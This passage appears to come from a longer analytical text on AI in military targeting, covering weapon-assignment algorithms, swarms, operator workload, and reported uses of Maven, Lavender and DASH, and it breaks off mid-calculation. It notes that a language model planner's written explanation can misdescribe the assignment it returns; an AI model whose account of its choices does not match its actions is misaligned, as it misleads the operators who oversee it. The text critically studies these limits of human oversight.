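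Palmas also had the software remove from the program's options any drone that was already down or had already struck, so the program did not have to learn this itself. With this restriction, it needed only about a tenth as much practice. On a real ship, the restriction could do harm if the sensors wrongly reported a drone as destroyed, because the program could no longer choose that drone.

### A language model as the planner

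Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center gave the assignment task to GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, without training it for the purpose (*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, 2025). Their software writes the distances, closing speeds, threat levels, priorities of the defended sites and previous assignment into a prompt, and the model returns a list of target numbers. The software checks the list and prompts the model again if the format is wrong. After repeated errors or delays, it uses a classical solver instead.

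In a two-dimensional simulation with ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three defended sites, the interceptors stopped every target, and the classical methods did about as well. Each reply took one or two seconds, while the best exact method in Pytlak and colleagues' tests solved a standard problem with ten weapons and ten targets in 0.004 seconds.

The model may have contributed little to this result. It was prompted to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, and the targets flew without manoeuvring. If the run began from a classical solver's answer, as the outline of the method suggests, the model could have succeeded mostly by keeping that answer. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, so the test is poor evidence of what current language models can do. Autenrieb and Ostermann call it a proof of concept and leave thorough benchmarking to later work.

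They count it as an advantage that nobody had to set numerical weights for distance, urgency and priority. But someone still supplied the threat levels and priorities, and the prompt included instructions to prefer short distances and protect important sites first. These are still value judgements, and without numerical weights it is harder to tell how much each one counts.

The model can also add a sentence explaining its choice, but the explanation may not match the assignment. In the sample reply that Autenrieb and Ostermann print, the explanation mentions reassigning interceptors 4 and 8 to deal with an urgent threat, yet the list of targets above it is identical to the previous assignment in their sample prompt. The sample prompt and reply are illustrations and may not come from the same run. Still, an operator who read only the explanation couldn't notice such a mismatch, and the software's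 checks wouldn't catch it because the list is well formed.

### What the reward and the simulator leave out

Palmas's program loses points only when a drone hits a protected zone, so firing carries no penalty. Every object in the simulator is hostile. Suppose again that drone B has a 10 per cent chance of being a friendly aircraft. As the previous section showed, firing at B then does net harm if the loss of the friendly aircraft is valued at more than 54. A reward that counts only threats still favours firing, so each time the situation came up in training, the program would become more likely to fire.

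A penalty for hitting friends has no effect if no friends appear in the simulator. If they appear as rarely as in real life, there may be too few for the program to learn from. A developer can make them more common, but a program that gets no estimate of each contact's identity will then act as if friends were more common than they are, and may hold fire when it should not. The choice of training examples therefore builds into a learned policy the base rate that matters so much for a classifier.

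Palmas reports that the program developed behaviour nobody had written into it, including treating some zones as "sacrificial" to shield more valuable ones. This follows from the reward, since the zones are worth 2, 5 and 10 and four weapons cannot protect them all. The asset-based formula can also give up some sites to save others, but its plan lists which ones, whereas someone has to watch the learned policy at work to notice the pattern. If the zone worth 2 contained housing, the commander would presumably want to know before the attack that the program might sacrifice it.

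A policy that works very well in the simulator can also work poorly elsewhere. In the two-drone example, keeping one interceptor back relies on the ship correctly detecting which drones have survived. If half of the surviving drones look destroyed, the ship doesn't fire at them again, and the expected remaining threat rises from 1.8 to 3.2, worse than the 2.7 from firing everything at once. A program trained in a simulator that reported every result correctly would still have learned to keep one back, which is the wrong policy under these conditions, and more training there would only have reinforced it.

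Palmas's drones follow preset paths and do not react to the defence, whereas a human attacker can change tactics after watching the defence work. Palmas lists decoys, coordinated attackers, gaps in detection and field trials as further work needed before real use.

### Two things called a swarm

In much of the assignment literature, "swarm" refers to a way of searching. Particle swarm optimisation, which imitates flocking birds, keeps many candidate plans and moves each one partly towards its own best earlier version and partly towards the best plan found so far among all the candidates. Bee-colony methods search more around promising plans, much as bees crowd to good flowers. Ant-colony methods mark the weapon-target pairings that occurred in good plans and choose marked pairings more often when building new candidates.

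These methods can all run on one computer aboard one ship. They usually find a good plan but can't prove that it is the best. Pytlak and colleagues write that heuristics, which include these methods, are still the most common approach in the field. Heuristics remain useful when a planner adds conditions that exact solvers can't easily handle, such as choosing a sensor together with each weapon.

The other kind of swarm is a group of machines that coordinate by exchanging messages, without a central controller directing each one. Such a group might use a bee-colony method, an exact solver or just a few fixed rules. A claim that a product uses "swarm intelligence" therefore doesn't establish how many machines are involved or whether any of them can act without orders.

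### Bidding and agreement

A commander's computer that has all the information can produce a better plan than a group of machines dividing the targets among themselves, but the group may lose that computer or its link to it. Machines that decide among themselves can continue without it, provided that they agree on which targets each will take. Without agreement, their fire may do little better than the random assignment described earlier.

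A common solution resembles an auction. Each machine calculates how much the total threat would fall if it fired at a given target, and sends that number to the others as a bid. They all apply the same rule to the same bids, so they arrive at the same plan without a leader.

Bids for the same target interfere with each other. Suppose that two ships have one interceptor each. Each can truthfully bid 7 for drone A, but if both fire at A, the threat falls by 9.1, not 14. Bids for different targets do not have this problem, because the assignment formula adds a separate term for each target. If one ship bids 7 for A and the other bids 4.2 for B, firing at both reduces the threat by 11.2.

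Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) build their method on this fact in *Distributed Marginal Return*. In each round, every machine lists all the single changes to its own assignments that would improve the current plan, and sends the list to the others. Each machine merges the lists, accepts the best change, and deletes every other change that involves the same weapon or a target affected by the accepted one. It repeats this with the remaining changes until the list is empty, and then the next round begins.

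The method can escape the trap that caught the greedy rule in the previous section. One ship there had a missile that worked well against both drones, and the gun was useful only against A. If the missile and the gun are on different ships, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Accepted changes | Threat left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 16 |
| 1 | Missile to A, gun to B | 6.4 |
| 2 | Gun moves from B to A | 6.2 |
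| 3 | Missile moves from A to B | 3.2 |

The greedy rule stopped at 6.2 because it never moved a weapon it had already assigned. Here the bidding reaches the best plan in the third round. It doesn't always do so, because it stops when no single change helps, even if swapping two weapons would.

Mammadov and colleagues compared their method with two older ones on 100 random problems with up to 30 targets and 15 machines, each carrying up to 10 weapons. Their method usually needed one round of messages to reach a result that the older methods only approached after three to six rounds. In another 100 problems, small enough for a computer to check every plan, it came very close to the best possible result within one or two rounds.

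Some of that advantage comes from the methods chosen for comparison. One of the older methods allows only one weapon per target, which Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge is an inherent disadvantage. The other accepts changes from only one machine at a time, so it needs more rounds. A machine with 10 weapons and 30 targets may send up to 300 bids in one round, and its neighbours have to pass them on if it cannot reach every other machine directly. The study counted rounds, but it would also be useful to know how much data each method sent.

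### Groups that learn together

In an auction, an engineer writes the bidding rule, whereas in multi-agent learning several machines learn their own policies while practising together, usually for a shared reward. One reason to try this is that the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of weapons. Four weapons and fifty drones allow 50⁴, or 6.25 million, combinations at every step, and fifteen weapons would allow about 3 × 10²⁵. A machine that chooses only for itself has fifty options.

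Machines that learn together can also need fewer messages. Two ships trained together may each take the drones on their own side without announcing it, but this may fail if a third ship joins or one of the two is lost. Training is also harder than for a single program, because each machine's partners keep changing their behaviour as they learn, and a shared reward does not show whose actions earned it.

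The evidence so far concerns flying more than assigning weapons. Palmas cites a 2022 study by Batra and colleagues in which small drones learned in simulation to fly in formation and chase one another, and the learned policies worked on real hardware without retraining. Palmas's own program controls all four weapons centrally. One of Palmas's plans for future work is to extend it to several coordinating defenders.

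### Lost messages and copied labels

Suppose two ships use messages to agree that ship 1 will fire at drone A and ship 2 at drone B, which would leave an expected threat of 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. If the messages are lost, both ships may fire at A, the more dangerous drone, leaving 0.9 + 6 = 6.9. If the ships agree but ship 1's launcher then jams and its warning is lost, ship 2 still fires at B, nobody fires at A, and the expected threat is 11.8. Had the warning arrived, ship 2 could have switched to A, leaving an expected threat of 9.

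Mammadov and colleagues guard against conflicting plans by making every machine wait for bids from all the others. If one machine sends no bid, perhaps because it has been sunk, the rest can't finish the round. A time limit would let them continue, but machines that had received different bids might then settle on different plans. The method also assumes that the machines don't know how many others there are, and Mammadov and colleagues don't explain how a machine can then tell that it has heard from everyone. They limited the number of rounds in their simulations but did not test the effect of lost messages.

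A wrong identity can do more damage than a lost message, because good communication spreads the error to every machine. In Mammadov and colleagues' method, all machines share the same list of targets and values. If one ship's software enters a returning friendly jet on that list as a missile, the other ships will calculate their bids correctly from the wrong entry and agree on which ship should fire, without establishing whether any ship should.

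A larger group can make this worse. Suppose that each ship's classifier wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless contacts, that the errors are independent, and that one ship's "hostile" label is enough to put a contact on everybody's list. With ten ships, the chance that a harmless contact ends up on the list is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

If three ships judged the contact separately and at least two had to agree, the chance of error would be about 0.3 per cent. The same network can therefore reduce errors or multiply them, depending on whether it collects independent judgements or copies the first one. But requiring agreement takes time, and the ships would miss some real attackers that only one of them had recognised.

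Groups can fail even when each member follows a sensible rule. Suppose two ships are both aiming at drone A, and each has a rule to cover any drone that nobody else is aiming at. Both detect that drone B is uncovered and turn to it. Now A is uncovered, so both turn back. If the launchers need time to turn, the ships might keep switching without ever firing. Testing one ship at a time would not reveal this problem. Autenrieb and Ostermann mention such switching as a risk of repeated reassignment, and their prompt discouraged frequent changes.

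More testing helps, but the assurance it gives is limited. If a group completes 500 independent simulated attacks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same simulator.

### How many machines one person can follow

Palmas intends the program to support human operators, who would approve or change its recommendations. In the simulator, the fastest drones can reach the nearest zone in about four seconds. The officer on the invented ship, who needs 20 seconds to examine a contact, could not check even one of these drones in time. At that speed, a person can realistically approve only the use of the policy for the whole attack.

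Researchers use "fan-out" to mean the number of robots one person can supervise to a required standard. If each machine needs a decision once a minute and each decision takes five seconds, the upper limit is roughly twelve machines, which would take up all the supervisor's time. Giving orders to groups raises the fan-out because one decision then covers many machines.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude that one person can. They studied a US military research exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in which one commander at a time used a virtual-reality headset to direct a swarm of ground robots and small drones through a mock town. The commander chose tactics such as surveying a building, and software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. In Oregon State University's account of the project, Adams compares this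 to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments to it.

A program estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, using data from sensors they wore. Of its 12,181 estimates, 3.2 per cent were above the threshold for overload, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions despite the overload and occasional loss of contact with vehicles.

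Only two people took part as commanders, and both had helped to develop the system, so the result is better evidence that the task is possible than that an ordinary officer could do it. The exercise also made identification unusually easy. Printed markers stood in for hostile people, non-combatants and other objects, and the robots read each marker and looked up what it represented, so the commander did not have to decide whether a blurred figure was a fighter. We also cannot tell from the workload figures whether a commander with spare attention would notice that one robot among a hundred had made a mistake.

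Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that kind of noticing in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They recruited 34 volunteers online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and the volunteer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort on a scale from 1 to 7.

When the number of drones changed by only two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. But after a decrease of this size, volunteers tended to report more effort than if the number had stayed the same, as though the strain of the larger swarm persisted. When the number changed by eight or more, the effect on effort faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. One volunteer said that a sudden increase "increased my stress and decreased performance".

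The experiment is small and its task is artificial. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often report a lost drone automatically, and that a real operator would spend more time giving orders and dealing with new problems. They consider a universal limit impractical because the number of drones one person can manage varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. A navy would have to test its own officers with its own equipment to learn how many machines one officer can supervise, and the tests would have to include the sudden jumps in numbers that a mass attack brings.

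## Software that plans the whole strike

An assignment program starts with a list of targets and a stock of weapons. Command software also draws up the list, works out how to carry out each attack and sends the plan to someone for approval. The US Maven Smart System and the tools that Israel has used in Gaza do some or all of this. Most of what the public knows about them comes from vendors, officials, leaks and a few experiments.

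Suppose the headquarters commanding the invented warship fears a missile attack on the ship from the coast. A drone's camera has picked up a long truck beside a valley road. Twenty minutes earlier, a receiver located a military radio 2 km away, and a patrol has reported a "possible launcher" in the same valley.

The software first merges the reports into one picture, so it has to estimate whether they concern one vehicle or three. If it joins them wrongly, it may attach the radio signal and the patrol's report to a timber lorry. It then nominates targets, ranking objects by how closely they resemble what the commander wants to attack. Both steps are predictions, and their results depend on how rare launchers are among long trucks.

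Proposing a plan is mostly optimisation: the program searches for the combination of aircraft, weapon, route and refuelling that meets all the conditions with the least time or risk. It also checks for conflicts. Suppose a jet would cross a valley at minute 12, and a friendly helicopter will be there from minute 10 to minute 13. Delaying the jet by two minutes means it crosses after the helicopter has left. Shephard Media's *US battle labs work with DARPA to evolve new ASTARTE C2 capability* describes airspace software that Raytheon developed for this kind of problem and that army and air force staff tried with live and simulated data. Such a program can't detect a conflict with a helicopter if nobody has entered its flight plan.

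Software can route the request for approval using only written rules. Suppose a colonel may approve attacks expected to harm no civilians, and all others go to a general. If nobody has recorded the family in a farmhouse beside the road, the estimate of civilian harm is zero and the request goes to the colonel. The missing record makes the attack look safer and also means that a lower-ranking officer checks it.

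A language model can summarize the reports, answer an officer's questions about them or draft alternative plans. If its summary leaves out the word "possible" from the patrol's report, the error is hard to notice because the summary still reads smoothly.

| Job | Main method | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Merge reports | Prediction | Joins two vehicles into one |
| Nominate targets | Prediction | Ranks a timber lorry as a launcher |
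| Propose plans | Optimisation | Breaks a condition that nobody entered |
| Check timing and airspace | Optimisation within fixed limits | Relies on an outdated flight plan |
| Route for approval | Written rules | Sends the request to the wrong level |
| Summarise and answer questions | Language model | Omits a doubt or adds a detail |

### Five steps at 95 per cent

If a plan depends on five steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

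0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

About 23 plans in 100 then contain at least one error. With ten such steps, the figure is 40 in 100.

Real chains can be more reliable than this. If one bad map causes errors at all five steps in the same few cases, up to 95 per cent of plans are still sound. A later step may also correct an earlier error, but only if a person or program at that step rechecks the evidence. A program that receives "launcher, grid square 14" and looks for a suitable aircraft would not normally check whether the truck is a launcher.

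The pilot will probably notice some errors in a strike plan, such as a wrong fuel figure. But if the truck chosen as the target is actually a timber lorry, the rest of the plan can be excellent and the jet will still arrive on time with a suitable weapon and destroy the lorry.

### The check that a faster chain drops

Suppose the five steps take a minute each, and a team then spends five minutes checking the plan against the original reports. The team handles one plan at a time and catches 80 per cent of the flawed plans.

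| Per hour | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans produced | 6 | 12 |
| Sound attacks | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Flawed attacks | 0.27 | 2.7 |

Dropping the check doubles the number of sound attacks but multiplies the number of flawed ones by ten. A commander who measures the team by targets per hour will see only an improvement, because the check takes half the time and does not increase the count. This gives the team a reason to drop the check even if nobody wants more mistakes.

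Military writing on these tools describes human review as an obstacle. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, quotes a 2021 book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, who wrote of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

Combining several systems into one can remove checks that nobody had thought of as checks. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, as saying that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems and can now go from target to attack in one. The old method was slow, and retyping coordinates surely caused errors, but it also meant that several people looked at each target. Nobody knows how often any of them stopped a bad strike, so the effect of losing those checks is also unknown.

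Speed can prevent mistakes too. If the truck drives off and a school bus parks in its place, a plan that took an hour is more dangerous than one that took five minutes. A staff that finishes planning early could also spend the time saved on checking, if its commander wants that.

### The DASH experiments

The most useful public measurements come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments in Las Vegas. Teams, mostly from private companies, write planning tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, try them in a simulated war. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the Air Force has divided command into 52 kinds of decision and that each sprint covers one of them.

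The first DASH sprint covered which actions against an object are "possible, permissible, and desirable", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Later sprints covered choosing weapons and writing whole plans. In May 2026, an experiment called MASH joined three tools.

| Experiment | Task | Speed | Published errors |
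|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Judge possible actions | Seven times faster than people | On par with people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | On par with people; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write whole plans | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | Best tools 97% valid, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan | Five or six tasks in the time of one | None |

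The speed figures are hard to interpret. For DASH 2, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses a general's numbers to calculate that the machines produced 400 times as many plans per minute as humans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither includes the time a person needs to read the plans.

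Reviewing every option could take a long time. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's official account, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At about 300 solutions per problem and 20 seconds per solution, an officer would need 100 minutes to look at the options for one problem. The tools ranked their answers, so in practice an officer would look at the first few. The published results don't give the figure that matters, which is how often the top answer was sound.

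Accounts of DASH 2 also seem to differ on how good the software's output was. Officially, the software was as accurate as people. But the general told Breaking Defense that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", with subtle errors such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and a battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. These accounts can all be true if people also make many mistakes. In DASH 3, fewer than half of the human plans passed, so "on par with human error" may be a low standard.

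DASH 3 is the strongest evidence in favour of planning software. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force news story, reports the 97 and 48 per cent figures. A gap that wide is unlikely to be an accident of scoring, but it compares the best machine results with typical human ones. Henley doesn't say how many plans were judged, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which came from a machine. The simulation couldn't fully include the weather, which had caused problems for the tools in DASH 2, so staff added its effects by hand. Organisers watched for hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, and observed none. One lieutenant who took part called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

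A plan also counts as valid if the aircraft, weapons, timing and fuel make it feasible. DASH 2 started from targets that someone had already identified, so it could not test whether they were the right ones. No published DASH result includes an estimate of civilian harm, although battle managers are supposed to weigh it.

MASH came closest to testing how errors accumulate, because one tool identified objects, a second matched weapons to them and a third wrote plans. If the tools' errors were independent, 91 per cent of the final plans would be sound with each tool 97 per cent reliable, but only 34 per cent with each 70 per cent reliable. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain who praised the "accurate options" and Ohlund's statement that analysis was continuing, but it gives no error rate. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*,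 Henley's official account of a later sprint, gives none either. An error rate from that sprint would have been particularly useful because the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first mainly to find objects in drone video. The project led to the Maven Smart System, command software whose main contractor is Palantir, a US data company. CSIS reports that the version US forces in the Middle East used in 2024 drew on 179 sources of data. Image-recognition programs put a yellow box around each possible target. In public demonstrations, a user selects a box, compares nearby aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

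Language models let staff ask questions about this material in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible plans. Anthropic's Claude had supplied these functions when CSIS wrote its analysis. CSIS also says analysts are responsible for reviewing the labels that the image programs produce.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026), which cites US Central Command. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found that the two countries reported hitting more targets in the first 100 hours than the US-led coalition hit in its first six months against Islamic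 State.

These figures are better evidence of the campaign's pace than of Maven's part in it. Planners may have prepared many of the opening day's targets long before, in which case the software mainly organised the attacks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. The officials did not say how many targets it found that people would have missed.

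An opinion article in Rudaw (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI. But Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, puts the actual pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day, so something other than the software was limiting the pace by then, perhaps aircraft, munitions, human review or a shortage of targets worth attacking.

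Rudaw also repeats a claim by Palantir's technology chief that one person prepared a thousand targets in two weeks, a task that had taken 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. Even working twelve hours a day without a day off, that person would have had about ten minutes per target. This is a vendor's claim, and it is less impressive without a count of the mistakes.

No such count is public. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it gives no error rate, and its figures on speed and staffing cannot support that conclusion. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told reporters that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI could do hours or days of work in seconds, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. His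 remarks do not establish how much of the evidence the person approving a strike sees.

The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report in which US officials said an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish whether Maven or a person nominated the school, or whether an old record had listed the building as something else, and those details have not been made public.

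In November, with the war still going on, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cited former officials who said the systems had largely done what their programmers intended and the people using them might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat who studies military AI, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven's figures count targets struck, and a program that raises that number cannot measure whether the strikes are winning the war.

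### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed allegations about any such system concern Israel's war in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four Israeli tools, including the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which lists buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. Both are used in the nomination step.

Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Fortune (2024) adds that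 Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Fortune could not verify the accounts because the officers were unnamed.

The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, with no published test to support the figure. It most likely means that one in ten of the 37,000 people marked, or about 3,700, were not militants. If it meant that the system had wrongly marked 10 per cent of the civilians it scored, in a population of about two million, the list would have had some 200,000 names. The figure also depends on what counts as a militant, and Abraham's sources said that some of those marked had only a loose connection to an armed group. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while using it.

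The Conversation cites a +972 report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and an earlier headline put its output at 100 a day.

The Israeli army calls the allegations completely false. IDF (2024), a statement last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to study. Under the army's procedures, an analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must assess each strike individually before deciding on it. The army says that the tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error, but it gives no figures for either claim.

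These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army mostly describes what its rules require, while the six officers describe what they and their colleagues did in the first weeks of the war. People under pressure sometimes ignore rules, and commanders sometimes relax them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The Jerusalem Post relays a report that senior Israeli officers debated whether AI recommendations got enough scrutiny, which suggests that not every analyst was following the procedure.

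The two accounts conflict on one point, though. If the army told officers to adopt the list without further checks, its statement that a name on the list was never sufficient is untrue for those weeks. Testimony from six officers with first-hand experience is substantial evidence for the allegation, even though they are unnamed. Records of how long each review took and how many names the analysts rejected could settle the question, and if they exist, the army holds them.

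### Chinese concepts and contracts

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* includes China among the countries whose armed forces have made AI integral to modern targeting. The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on Chinese military power describes a concept called multi-domain precision warfare. Its aim, much the same as the Pentagon's own, is for commanders to use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's network of forces and then strike them with combined units from several services.

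Procurement records are firmer evidence than doctrine because they show that a buyer agreed to pay. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) identified 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, including some for command and for target recognition. But a contract doesn't establish that the product works or that any unit uses it. Both sources are several years old, and neither measured a working system's speed or errors, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the American DASH figures.

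### Fewer civilians harmed, or more

The Israeli army says that such technology helps to reduce unintended harm to civilians. Feldstein, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, says that faster targeting combined with doubtful accuracy leads to more deaths. The army may be referring to the harm from each strike, and Feldstein to the total, which is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm from each. If an air force goes from 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each to 1,000 that kill an average of 0.1, total deaths double from 50 to 100.

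Software could make each strike safer by gathering the data and leaving analysts more time to examine each target, and the law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. But the evidence suggests that armies have used much of the saving in other ways. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli military used the time to pursue more targets.

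In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation, Shabibi (2026) argues the opposite from early US use. The military brought Maven's image recognition to Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The timing alone can't establish the cause, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, which could have raised the harm without any software. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is also still classified.

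A case from Syria illustrates how better detection can do harm. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, who draws on a 2026 book by Katrina Manson, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who lost an arm, says the three men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home. The other two died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review.

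If that account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but someone misinterpreted the detection. Without Maven, the three men would probably have driven past unnoticed. A more sensitive detector gives a force more objects to misjudge, so it reduces harm only if the force judges them well enough.

Gaza is hard to use as evidence for either claim, because the army's policy on casualties affected the results as much as any software could. Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked marked men at home at night, with their families there, and used another tool, "Where's Daddy?", to learn when they had arrived. Even an error-free list would have led to many civilian deaths under that policy. The software made the policy practical on a large scale, which is a separate criticism from saying that it picked the wrong people.

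A fair test would compare strikes that began with a software nomination to other strikes on similar targets under the same rules, using casualty counts from someone other than the attacker. If Maven logs which detections led to which strikes, the Pentagon could probably start from its own records, but it has not published even the number of strikes involved.

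## What the person who approves a strike can check

American and Israeli commanders say that a person always makes the final decision to use force. How much this protects anyone depends on what that person can find out in the time available, and on whether the strike goes ahead if they find out nothing. An officer can approve each strike, veto one already under way, or set limits in advance and let a weapon select targets within them.

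Suppose the software in the valley example has labelled a timber lorry as a missile launcher. The officer who must approve the strike sees a picture of the lorry, the label, the radio signal and the patrol's report, and has to decide before the lorry drives off or the queue of other cases gets too long. That may be enough time to notice logs on the trailer, or the word "possible" in the patrol's report. But if the software has attached another vehicle's radio signal to the lorry, the officer may see no sign of the mistake on the screen.

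An officer with a veto sees a countdown or the view from the weapon's camera, and may have between ten seconds and two minutes to decide. The officer might notice people walking up to a lorry targeted as a launcher, but this helps only if the weapon can still turn away. The officer is poorly placed to question whether the lorry is a launcher, because checking takes longer and someone appears to have settled it already.

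A commander who sets limits in advance might authorise attacks on launchers in that valley between two and four in the morning. They never see the lorry, but they have hours or days to study the area and the weapon's test results. They could learn that timber lorries use the road at night, and exclude the road. Once the weapon is active, they can't correct a mistake about a particular vehicle unless they keep a veto.

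### Twenty seconds a case

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each case gets through 1,800 cases in a ten-hour shift without a break. Suppose that 10 per cent of the cases are wrong and the officer catches a third of those:

1,800 × 0.10 = 180 wrong cases

180 ÷ 3 = 60 caught

180 − 60 = 120 approved by mistake.

If the officer approves every sound case, 120 of the 1,740 approved strikes are wrong, or about 7 per cent. Human approval has lowered the error rate only from 10 per cent to 7. (One Israeli officer described reviews of about this length for Lavender's targets, though Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider the early reports of reviews lasting seconds probably incorrect.)

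An officer who spends five minutes on each case and catches four in five errors, as in the earlier planning example, handles a fifteenth as many cases but lets through only a fiftieth as many errors.

When the officer has only a veto, unexamined cases go ahead, as with the twelve aircraft approaching the ship. If the officer examines only half of the 1,800 cases, 150 errors pass under a veto, compared with 60 when each strike needs approval.

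### Advice that nobody could check

The catch rate of one third is invented, and it matters more than any other number here. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, would lower the rate. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is the better guide.

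The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, and each image carried a symbol for an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, with equal probability. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a simulated missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

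| | Experiment 1, in person | Experiment 2, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or hold fire changed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct final answers when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and people changed their answers in 65 per cent of disagreements even when a plain machine displayed its verdicts in a text box.

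Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, they could not look at the marked images again, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible, not as random. They did have one clue. If errors are independent, a random adviser agrees with anyone half the time, while an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time would agree with a person who is right 72 per cent of the time in

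0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 ≈ 68 per cent

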